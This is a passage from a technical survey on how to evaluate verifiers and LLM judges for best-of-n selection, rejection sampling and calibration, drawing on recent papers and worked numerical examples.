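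A scorer can even do well without seeing the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using activations from after it had read the question but before it began to answer. The probes had some success, though they generalized poorly to questions that required mathematical reasoning. On financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared such a probe with one that also had access to the answer, and the second probe's AUC was only 0.06 to 0.10 higher. A probe that reads only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, so it provides no lift.

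Machine translation researchers have dealt with the same problem for years, since they also test automatic scores against human ones. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that the field's main annual evaluation usually computed correlations separately for each source text, but pooled all translations in 2021 and reported both versions in 2022. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, some of which are trained without information needed to judge quality, so the evaluation is flawed if one of them ranks well.

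*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) applied this check to 26 metrics for English-to-German translation. One was a sentinel that scored translations using only the source text, so every translation of the same text got the same score. It ranked 13th by pooled correlation, with 0.262 compared with 0.149 for BLEU, a long-established metric based on word overlap. Within each source text, its correlation was zero and it tied for last place. It is easy to run the same test on a verifier by replacing each score with the average for its problem and recomputing the benchmark result. None of the performance that remains comes from ranking answers to the same problem.

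Within-problem ranking can also be a better guide to which score to use. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of getting a model to rate its own answers and used the ratings as weights in a vote. It also measured how often a correct answer got a higher rating than a wrong answer to the same question. The methods that did better on this measure were also more useful for voting. The best, at 62.3%, matched the accuracy of plain voting with 46% fewer answers. The worst, at 52.2%, needed only 10% fewer, although it had the lowest calibration error of the four. Four methods are not many, but the averages cover nine models and four datasets.

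### A moderate correlation and a weak choice

Landesberg measured the effect on best-of-*n* directly. The main experiment tested general answer quality, so its results apply more to preference judges than to verifiers of correctness. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers for each. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them written under a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The reference labels were quality scores already stored with the data, which Landesberg notes are only proxies for true quality.

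The main outcome measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (*O*_judge − *O*_random) / (*O*_best − *O*_random)

The three terms are the average reference scores of the judge's pick, a random answer, and the best available answer. For correctness labels, recovery is the judge's lift divided by a perfect verifier's lift. It has the same form as the ratio Wen and colleagues used for policies. Recovery is 0% in the first example above and 100% in the second.

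The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers and at 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Most of the variation in the scores was between prompts: 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. These shares show how little the within-prompt ranking contributes to the global figure. The global correlation is a weighted sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations:

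*r* = *r*_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + *r*_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is only about 0.06. A judge that had the same agreement on prompt averages but could not rank answers within a prompt would still have a global correlation of about 0.41.

The within-prompt correlation, by contrast, is directly linked to recovery. Suppose the reference and judge scores for a prompt follow a standard bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. An answer's expected reference score is then ρ times its judge score. The highest judge score among *n* answers is on average as large as the highest reference score, so the selected answer's expected reference score is ρ times that of the best answer, and recovery equals ρ. This model predicts a recovery of 27% here. The actual figure is 6 points lower, which Landesberg attributes to ties and other departures from the model.

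Five other judges, tested on a shared sample of about 500 prompts, stayed close to this rule.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The global correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It also ranks the five judges correctly by recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. A stronger model is probably better at both recognizing difficulty and comparing answers, so a global measure can rank judges correctly even when it exaggerates how useful each one is. The ranking is less reliable when the scorers are of different kinds, such as a probe that reads only the question and one that reads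 the answer.

Global measures also depend on which answers are in the test. Landesberg's data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it in the test raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. So even recovery means little unless the test answers resemble those the system will choose from in use.

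A smaller test used correctness labels on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. The global correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer because only 30% of the variation in correctness came from differences between problems. For right-or-wrong labels, this share depends on how much the policy's success rate varies from problem to problem. In the example of easy and hard problems, it is 64%. If the policy is about equally good at every problem in a test set, a verifier can't raise its score much by recognizing difficulty.

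The main experiment mixed answers from different policies, whereas best-of-*n* normally samples from one. Landesberg also ran a pilot with four answers from a single Llama model, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2%. With 24 prompts, the pilot is too small to show whether answers from one policy are that much harder to choose between. None of these experiments trained a policy, so the consequences for reinforcement learning follow from the advantage formula, not from a measurement.

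### Ties and direct comparison

In the main experiment, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about 67% of pairs. When the scores differed, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip lowers its agreement to 55.2%. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time, so selecting one answer nearly always meant choosing at random among those tied.

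The ties arise mainly because the judge gives similar answers the same few scores. It used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, which Landesberg describes as a major bottleneck, but that alone can't explain the ties. If the answers to a prompt were spread evenly over 20 levels, only 5% of pairs would tie. In Landesberg's simulation, reducing a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%.

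Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help, because the winner and any ties stay the same. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges in this way, their global correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed. By contrast, scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% on the 500-prompt subsample and raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%.

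Another remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. On 7,000 matched pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge could distinguish many answers it had scored equally. When separate scores tied but the reference rated one answer higher, the direct comparison nearly always picked one, and 78.5% of those choices were right. But the test was best-of-2, which is easier than best-of-4, and 500 of the pairs inflated recovery by pairing a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one.

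With four candidates, the results were mixed.

| Test | Judge | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best-of-4, 3,741 prompts, some comparisons missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best-of-4, 100 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best-of-4, 40 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

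Landesberg calls the second result exploratory because almost none of the prompts had a complete set of comparisons. In the last two tests, where the sets were complete, direct comparison led to worse choices and used more than twice as many tokens. Those tests were small, though, and some of their results are odd. With separate scores, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% on these 40 prompts but about 21% in the large experiment, and using only four of the six comparisons worked slightly better than using all six. Direct comparison can probably recover a signal that ties hide, but it is still unclear how useful it is for larger groups of answers.

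### Finer scores from the same judge

A judge's written score also leaves out information the model has computed. Before writing a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible score. If it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, it will usually write 4, just as it would if it were certain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which is 4.4 here. The method then averages over repeated evaluations and over separate criteria, such as whether the output has the right format and whether the logs show errors. It puts both answers in one prompt and scores each, which combines finer scoring with direct comparison.

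They tested it mainly on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, with hidden tests that check the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary judge, gave both answers the same score in 26.7% of comparisons with a single evaluation and in 5.5% after averaging 16 evaluations. Weighted scores from the same model produced no ties. Using the probabilities of 20 score levels instead of one raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

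In one example, two solutions tried to speed up a database query without changing its output, and only one passed the hidden tests. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge scored the correct solution higher 12 times, tied the two 88 times, and never scored the wrong one higher. If a coin flip settled each tie, it would be right about 56 times. The weighted score on the same scale ranked the correct solution higher 69 times and the wrong one higher 31 times, and a 20-point scale improved this to 77 and 23. The weighted score therefore contains more information, but it also turns many ties into mistakes.

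Selection raised success rates but recovered less than half of the possible gain. With five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, Kwok and colleagues raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so they recovered about 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, they chose among one attempt from each of three models. This raised the success rate from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%, a recovery of about 25%. To avoid comparing every pair, they compare each candidate only with a few early leaders. With 20 candidates per task, using three leaders gave 66.2% accuracy, against 67.4% for a full tournament that needed almost three times as many comparisons.

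The method needs the model's token probabilities, which the providers of several leading models withhold. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write its reasoning and gave that to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. This approach was 80.1% accurate on a single evaluation, compared with 74.9% for the scores that GPT-5.5 wrote itself.

They also used the finer scores in GRPO, where the policy otherwise learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Adding a score for reasoning quality reduced the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy in mathematics by about 10%. When every answer in a group is wrong, the policy learns which ones the verifier scores higher, so the benefit depends on whether higher-scored reasoning is closer to being correct.

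### When global measures are the right ones

Some decisions do require comparisons between problems. If a system has produced one answer to each of many problems and people can check only some of the answers, they need to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Checking the half scored lowest by the verifier that recognizes only difficulty would catch 90% of the errors, compared with 10% for the verifier that ranks only within problems.

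Global AUC is the right measure for choosing which answers people should review, although which score works best also depends on how many answers they can check. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a probe with a language-model judge in six combinations of model and dataset. When people could review 5% of answers, the probe found more errors in all six, and the share of wrong answers among those left unreviewed was 0.38 to 2.01 percentage points lower than with the judge. Discarding doubtful answers is a similar task, and a score with a mediocre AUC can remove many correct answers too. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a confidence score with an AUC of 0.71 could reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding 52% of the correct answers.

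Problem-level scores can also help decide where to use more computation. Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens of each answer to decide how many answers to sample for a question, and certainty in the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. They chose these measures because the opening of an answer was more informative about the question and the end was more informative about the answer. This method reached 79.5% accuracy with about 18% of the tokens used by a plain vote over 256 answers, which reached 78.7%. When Landesberg tried to decide which prompts to send to a better judge, the gap between the top two scores did not help. Adding the prompt's average score, a rough measure of difficulty, captured 11% to 31% of the possible benefit, depending on the budget.

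When whole models are compared, averaging scores over thousands of problems cancels most random errors on individual answers, so a judge that chooses badly between two answers may still identify the better model. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human judgment was above 0.9 for comparisons between translation systems but below 0.5 for individual segments of text. Landesberg accordingly considers global agreement appropriate for ranking models. But if all the models answer the same problems, the problems' difficulty also cancels out of this comparison, and the most direct test is whether the models' average scores follow their true averages. A systematic preference for one model's style would distort those averages however many problems there were.

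## Errors at the top of the ranking in best-of-n and rejection sampling

In best-of-*n* and rejection sampling, wrong answers with low scores do no harm, no matter how many the policy generates. But the system may return a wrong answer with a very high score, and each extra sample is another chance to generate one. Accuracy on a fixed test set gives both kinds of wrong answer the same weight.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

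Suppose a test set has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Verifier A accepts 80% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Verifier B accepts all of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Both have a static accuracy of 90%. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is also 0.8 for both, so the rescaled measure that corrects for unbalanced test sets doesn't distinguish them either.

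With many attempts, the success rate of rejection sampling on a problem approaches the verifier's precision there. If the policy is right with probability *p*, the factor *a* / *s* in the earlier formula for rejection sampling gives this precision:

precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The second term in the denominator is zero for A, so every answer it accepts is correct. B's precision depends on how often the policy is right. It is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%, if the policy is right half the time, but only 0.1 / 0.28, or about 36%, if the policy is right 10% of the time. In the second case, the policy writes nine wrong answers for every correct one, and B accepts a fifth of the wrong ones.

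Because A is strict, it also rejects some correct answers and therefore needs more attempts. The table shows how often each verifier leads to a correct answer, counting a problem with no accepted answer as a failure.

| Attempts allowed | A, policy right 10% | B, policy right 10% | A, policy right 50% | B, policy right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 28% | 26% | 87% | 81% |
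| 16 | 74% | 36% | >99% | 83% |
| 64 | >99% | 36% | >99% | 83% |

B is better for the first two or three attempts, and A is better after that. Iyengar generalizes the first half of this pattern by proving that, with *N* attempts, false positives lower the success rate by at most *N* times the average false positive rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point with ten attempts, but with a thousand attempts the bound is 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

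The precision formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average *p* for a whole test set can be badly misleading. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports results for best-of-32 on 512 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy was right about 21% of the time without selection, and best-of-32 with a perfect verifier reached 77%. Flipping 10% of the perfect verifier's verdicts reduced this to 53%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 29%. With *p* at 21%, the formula predicts 71% when 10% of verdicts are flipped. The actual result is much lower because the policy's success rate varies between problems. On a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, a verifier with 90% accuracy on both correct and wrong answers has a precision of only 16%.

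### The ceiling set by false positives

For verifier B, no number of attempts raises the success rate above B's precision. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument about unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. As the verifier, they used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. These tests miss many bugs, so much larger test suites (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) determined which programs were correct. The verifier never rejects a correct program, so its only errors, like B's, are accepting incorrect ones.

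If a model can resample without limit until a program passes the tests, its accuracy equals the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would let them match it.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong (one minus the precision), and find that it is higher for weaker models. Iyengar used the usual definition, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found the opposite trend on HumanEval+. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97. Both results can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are probably closer to correct and more likely to pass. A false positive rate measured on one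 model's answers may therefore be very different from the rate on another's.

If a verifier gives scores, adjusting its acceptance threshold can partly correct for its tendency to accept more wrong answers from stronger models. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on two Llama models' wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would give. A test suite that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust.

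### Why late acceptances are less reliable

In some applications, returning a wrong answer is worse than returning none. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, a wrong one a penalty, and no program a reward of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they did not subtract anything for computation. With lower penalties, some models, including the Code Llama family, could use many more attempts.

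A limit on the number of draws helps because answers that pass late are wrong more often. Although each draw is independent, a run of rejections is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of answers correct, and the other 42% are hard, with 13% correct. It also assumes that the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

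With these figures, about 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. A rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so 42% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are wrong. This share rises to 58% on the third attempt and eventually approaches 63%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. If a wrong program is no worse than no answer, the extra attempts still help a little, since they only happen on tasks that would otherwise go unanswered.

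*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. The more attempts a model needed before an answer passed, the more likely that answer was to be a false positive. This affects training data too, because projects often sample many answers to a hard problem and keep the one that passes.

### Stricter thresholds and repeated judgments

The comparison of A and B suggests using a lenient threshold for a few attempts and a strict one for many. Iyengar found this on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that a software repair was correct. With one attempt, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. It worked best to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or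 more.

Another way to reduce false positives is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This raises the ceiling only if it improves the ratio of true to false acceptances. Iyengar shows that, for a given problem, a majority of *k* judgments lowers the ceiling when

*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

where *F*ₖ and *T*ₖ are the false and true positive rates of the majority verdict, and *F*₁ and *T*₁ are those of a single judgment. This can happen when many wrong answers mislead most judges.

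On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it happened for 61% of problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one judgment to nine raised the false positive rate from 50.7% to 53.4% and the true positive rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine judgments instead of one cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptances of correct answers by 7%. With 64 answers per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

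### Verifier gain

Precision also gives a simple way to estimate lift without running rejection sampling. Lu and colleagues tested how well verifier gain, which is precision minus the policy's accuracy, predicts measured improvement. They used each of twelve models, the three smallest from each of four families, as both a policy and a verifier, which gave 144 pairs. The correlation between verifier gain and measured improvement, averaged over nine sets of tasks, was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, since verifier gain describes the limit of many attempts.

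Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate as verifiers, but their verifier gain on their own answers didn't improve. They were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. In tests on answers from other model families, gain fell as the answers became more similar to those the verifier would write. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a verifier from a different family than the model that writes the answers.

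Differences between policies could produce part of this correlation, because the predicted and measured gains both subtract the same policy accuracy. More importantly, verifier gain equals the lift with unlimited attempts only for a single problem, or when the policy's accuracy and the verifier's error rates are the same on every problem. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the other half. Verifier B's precision over all answers is 83%, so its verifier gain is 33 points. But its precision is 98% on the easy problems and 36% on the hard ones, which averages to 67%, so the actual lift is only 17 points. The pooled figure is too high because most of the correct answers B accepts come from the easy problems.

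The verifier described earlier, which detects only how difficult a problem is, is the extreme case, with a verifier gain of 40 points and no lift. Calculating precision separately for each problem and then averaging would avoid this error, but it requires several answers to each problem.

### When the top score is wrong

Best-of-*n* has no fixed threshold. The winning score tends to rise as *n* grows, so the result depends on an ever smaller group of top-scoring answers. Iyengar shows that when the number of possible scores is limited, the accuracy of best-of-*n* approaches the precision among answers with the highest score that ever occurs.

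Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. The verifier gives every correct answer 0.9, 99% of wrong answers 0.1, and the other 1% of wrong answers 1.0. On this problem, its AUC is 0.99 and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 99.5%. Best-of-*n* is correct if the policy writes at least one correct answer and no wrong answer that scores 1.0. The probability of this is 0.995^*n* − 0.495^*n*.

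| *n* | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* accuracy | 50% | 92% | 96% | 92% | 61% | 0.7% |

The verifier ranks answers within a problem almost perfectly here, but best-of-*n* with a large enough *n* does worse than a random pick. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.5 would be right 99% of the time, since it treats scores of 0.9 and 1.0 alike.

Iyengar's tests on real answers include a milder case on GPQA. Choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many judges and reward models, gave only about 43% accuracy, while a single judgment reached 46% to 49%. On MATH-500, the same method gave 86% to 93%, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with judges.

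### What the ROC curve determines

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves general versions of these examples. The theorems concern a single problem, with answers that are either right or wrong and are drawn independently from a fixed policy. *T*(*F*) denotes the verifier's true positive rate at false positive rate *F*, so *T* is its ROC curve on that problem.

The theorems show that the curve and the policy's accuracy *p* determine the accuracy of both methods. No other feature of the verifier matters. For rejection sampling, the accuracy is the precision at the chosen threshold, and the average number of draws is 1 / (*p* × *T*(*F*) + (1 − *p*) × *F*). For best-of-*n*, if the scores either are discrete or have a probability density, the accuracy for *n* of at least 2 is

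1 − (1 − *p*) × *n* × ∫₀¹ ψ(*F*)^(*n*−1) d*F*, where ψ(*F*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *T*(*F*))

Here ψ(*F*) is the chance that the verifier rejects a random answer at that threshold. Raising it to a high power makes all but its largest values negligible, and those occur where *F* is close to zero. Performance at large *n* therefore depends on the bottom-left corner of the curve, where the verifier accepts very few answers.

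For *n* = 2 the formula reduces to *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × AUC, so AUC within the problem is exactly the right measure for best-of-2. For larger *n*, AUC gives too much weight to parts of the curve that no longer affect the choice.

Several results require a concave curve, meaning one that never gets steeper as the false positive rate rises. With such a curve, a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct, and neither method loses accuracy as the number of draws grows. If best-of-*n* accuracy on a problem declines as draws increase, the curve is therefore not concave. This was the case in the last example, where the highest-scoring answers were all wrong.

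If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-*n* for the same average number of draws, provided that some threshold gives that average. For example, with a perfect verifier and a policy that is right half the time, rejection sampling needs two draws on average and always returns a correct answer. Best-of-2 also uses two draws but is right only 75% of the time, because it stops at two even if both answers are wrong and draws a second even if the first is correct. However, best-of-*n* can run its draws in parallel, and the number of draws is known beforehand.

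The advantage disappears with unlimited draws. If *T*(0) = 0 and the curve is smooth near the origin (continuously differentiable), both methods approach

*T*′(0) × *p* / (*T*′(0) × *p* + 1 − *p*)

where *T*′(0) is the slope at the origin. This is the precision formula with the slope in place of TPR / FPR. Verifier B's curve has a slope of 5 there, which gives the same 36% and 83% as before. If *T*(0) is above zero, as it is for A, some threshold accepts correct answers and no wrong ones, and both methods can reach 100%.

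Dorner and colleagues also connect this limit to training. With an accept-or-reject reward, the optimal policy approaches the rejection-sampling distribution as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, but an actual training run may not reach that optimum.

### Why small samples don't predict large ones

Early gains from rejection sampling depend on the opposite end of the curve, the top-right corner, where the verifier accepts almost everything. The curve's shape there is a poor guide to its shape at the other end. Dorner and colleagues prove that even knowing the exact accuracy up to some budget does not determine the limit as the budget grows. For rejection sampling, the same early results are compatible with a final accuracy of 0 or 1. Even if the curve is known to be concave and accuracy is still rising, further draws might bring no gain or lead to perfect accuracy. The paper proves a similar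 result for best-of-*n*.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both policies and verifiers. The verifiers reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the scores were averaged. For a few GSM8K problems, they sampled 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curves and predicted the accuracy of best-of-n and rejection sampling. The predictions were very close, with errors below one percentage point in one highlighted case. But they used the same answers to estimate the curves and simulate the selection, so this mainly checks the formulas, not how well a curve estimated from one sample predicts results on another. On one problem, several verifiers gave almost identical results up to best-of-3 and then diverged.

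They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted a problem with no accepted answer as wrong. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-*n* for the same average number of draws, but the difference vanished as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few draws but differently with more. The theorems don't guarantee these results for a whole test set, where the policy's accuracy and the ROC curve vary from problem to problem.

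The impossibility result covers every curve that could fit the early data, and real verifiers may be more predictable. Iyengar fitted a model of problem difficulty and verifier errors to between 8 and 64 labeled answers per problem. For programming problems checked with real tests, the model predicted success rates up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.1 points. When the system picked the highest-scoring software repair, the same approach had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple power-law curve, even though the forecast went only to 16 attempts. Selection by top score depends on rare, extreme scores, which a small sample may not contain.

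### Falling returns in robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues looked for falling returns in simulated robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). The policy proposes *n* short sequences of actions, and a physics simulator predicts what each would do over the next five control steps. One sequence is chosen using a score that weights safety and progress equally, and the process repeats. Because the score is based on a few predicted steps rather than a finished task, it is only loosely comparable to a verifier of final answers. Khattar and colleagues added known errors to the verifier's simulator and compared the results with those from an accurate simulator.

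The clearest drop in safe completion (finishing the task without breaking a safety rule) came in the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with a verifier that made the robot arm respond too strongly to commands. Safe completion fell from 82% at *n* = 30 to 70% at *n* = 75, and the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%.

Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, and Khattar and colleagues chose this group of tasks after seeing the results. The 12-point drop is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it. With 18 runs per task instead of 10, the drop was similar, from 77% to 64%, while the accurate verifier stayed above 80%. But the flawed verifier's average score for its chosen actions also fell between *n* = 30 and *n* = 75, so results didn't simply get worse while scores rose.

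Sampling more candidates still helped slightly across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error. Safe completion rose from 43.8% at *n* = 1 to 47.0% at *n* = 75, compared with 49.8% for the accurate verifier. Violations fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, while the accurate verifier reduced them to 4.5%.

A separate analysis of individual decisions gives better evidence that errors collect at the top of the ranking. Khattar and colleagues reused saved sets of 75 candidate actions to study one type of error, random noise in the predicted positions of objects. From the actions that the verifier predicted to be safe, they picked the one with the most progress. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when they used only the first five candidates in each set, and in 161 when they used all 75. Filtering out predicted violations can't remove these errors, because the verifier predicted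 that these actions were safe.

Khattar and colleagues got somewhat better results by drawing an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. At *n* = 75, the best degree of randomness raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and from 48.7% to 53.0% when it responded too weakly. With noisy object positions, the gain was only about one point. The best degree of randomness differed between the three kinds of error.

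## Calibration and the uses that depend on it

Best-of-*n* uses only the order of a verifier's scores, but some methods treat a score as a probability. These methods work as intended only if the verifier is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of answers that are correct. It then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. Take an invented set of 100 answers that receive only three different scores:

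| Score | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0.3 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.222, and lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. Changing the three scores to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.18. The Brier score usually stays above zero even with perfect calibration (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025, *Know What You Don't Know*).

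They also point out that measures based on bins can give a good result to a verifier that scores every answer the same. In the example, 36 of the 100 answers are correct, so a verifier that scores everything at 0.36 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but useless for selection. Its Brier score is 0.230, slightly worse than that of the original, overconfident verifier, because the Brier score also depends on how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones.

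But the Brier score pools answers to all problems, so a verifier can also improve its score by recognizing which problems are hard. The verifier described earlier that detects only difficulty has a Brier score of just 0.09, but its lift is zero. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence methods. The one with the best Brier score (0.173) was less useful for voting than the one that ranked answers best within a question, which had a Brier score of 0.182.

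Calibration also depends on the policy. Verifier B from the previous section accepts a fifth of wrong answers. If the policy is right half the time, 83% of the answers B accepts are correct, so 0.83 is a calibrated score for them. If the policy is right 10% of the time, only 36% of accepted answers are correct, and 0.83 is far too high. A verifier can therefore be calibrated on a fixed test set and overconfident with a weaker policy, even if its true and false positive rates stay the same.

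### What each use requires

The last column of this table assumes that the same order-preserving rescaling, such as taking square roots, applies to every score.

| Use | What the scores must get right | Can rescaling change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | Order within each problem | No |
| Score-weighted voting | Relative sizes within each problem | Yes, unless it multiplies all scores by the same factor |
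| Acceptance thresholds, abstention, early stopping | Order across problems, with a suitable threshold | Not if the threshold is rescaled too |
| Dividing compute among problems | The probability of success itself | Yes |
| Training with group-normalized rewards | Relative gaps within each group | Yes, unless it is linear |

A better-calibrated verifier may select better answers in best-of-*n*, but only if it also ranks them better. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* introduces a verifier that scores all the answers to a problem together, using the policy's internal activations and the agreement between final answers. With 64 answers per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the verifier's Brier score on AIME, a mathematics competition, was about half that of a probe that scores each answer separately. On AMC12, an easier competition, its best-of-64 accuracy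 was 58.7%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. The paper attributes such gains to better calibration, but they must come from better ranking within problems, since a verifier affects best-of-*n* only through that ranking.

### Weighted voting

Suppose one solution gives the answer 36 and has a score of 0.9, while two others give 40 and have scores of 0.4 each. The totals are 0.9 and 0.8, so 36 wins a weighted vote. Taking the square root of each score changes the totals to 0.95 and 1.26, so 40 wins, although best-of-3 returns 36 in both cases.

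Calibration doesn't determine which total is right. The two solutions that reach 40 are either both right or both wrong, so the sum of their scores is not the probability that 40 is correct. The scores are also inconsistent, since a 90% chance for 36 and a 40% chance for 40 add up to more than 100%. This can happen whenever a verifier scores each solution separately, even if it is calibrated on average.

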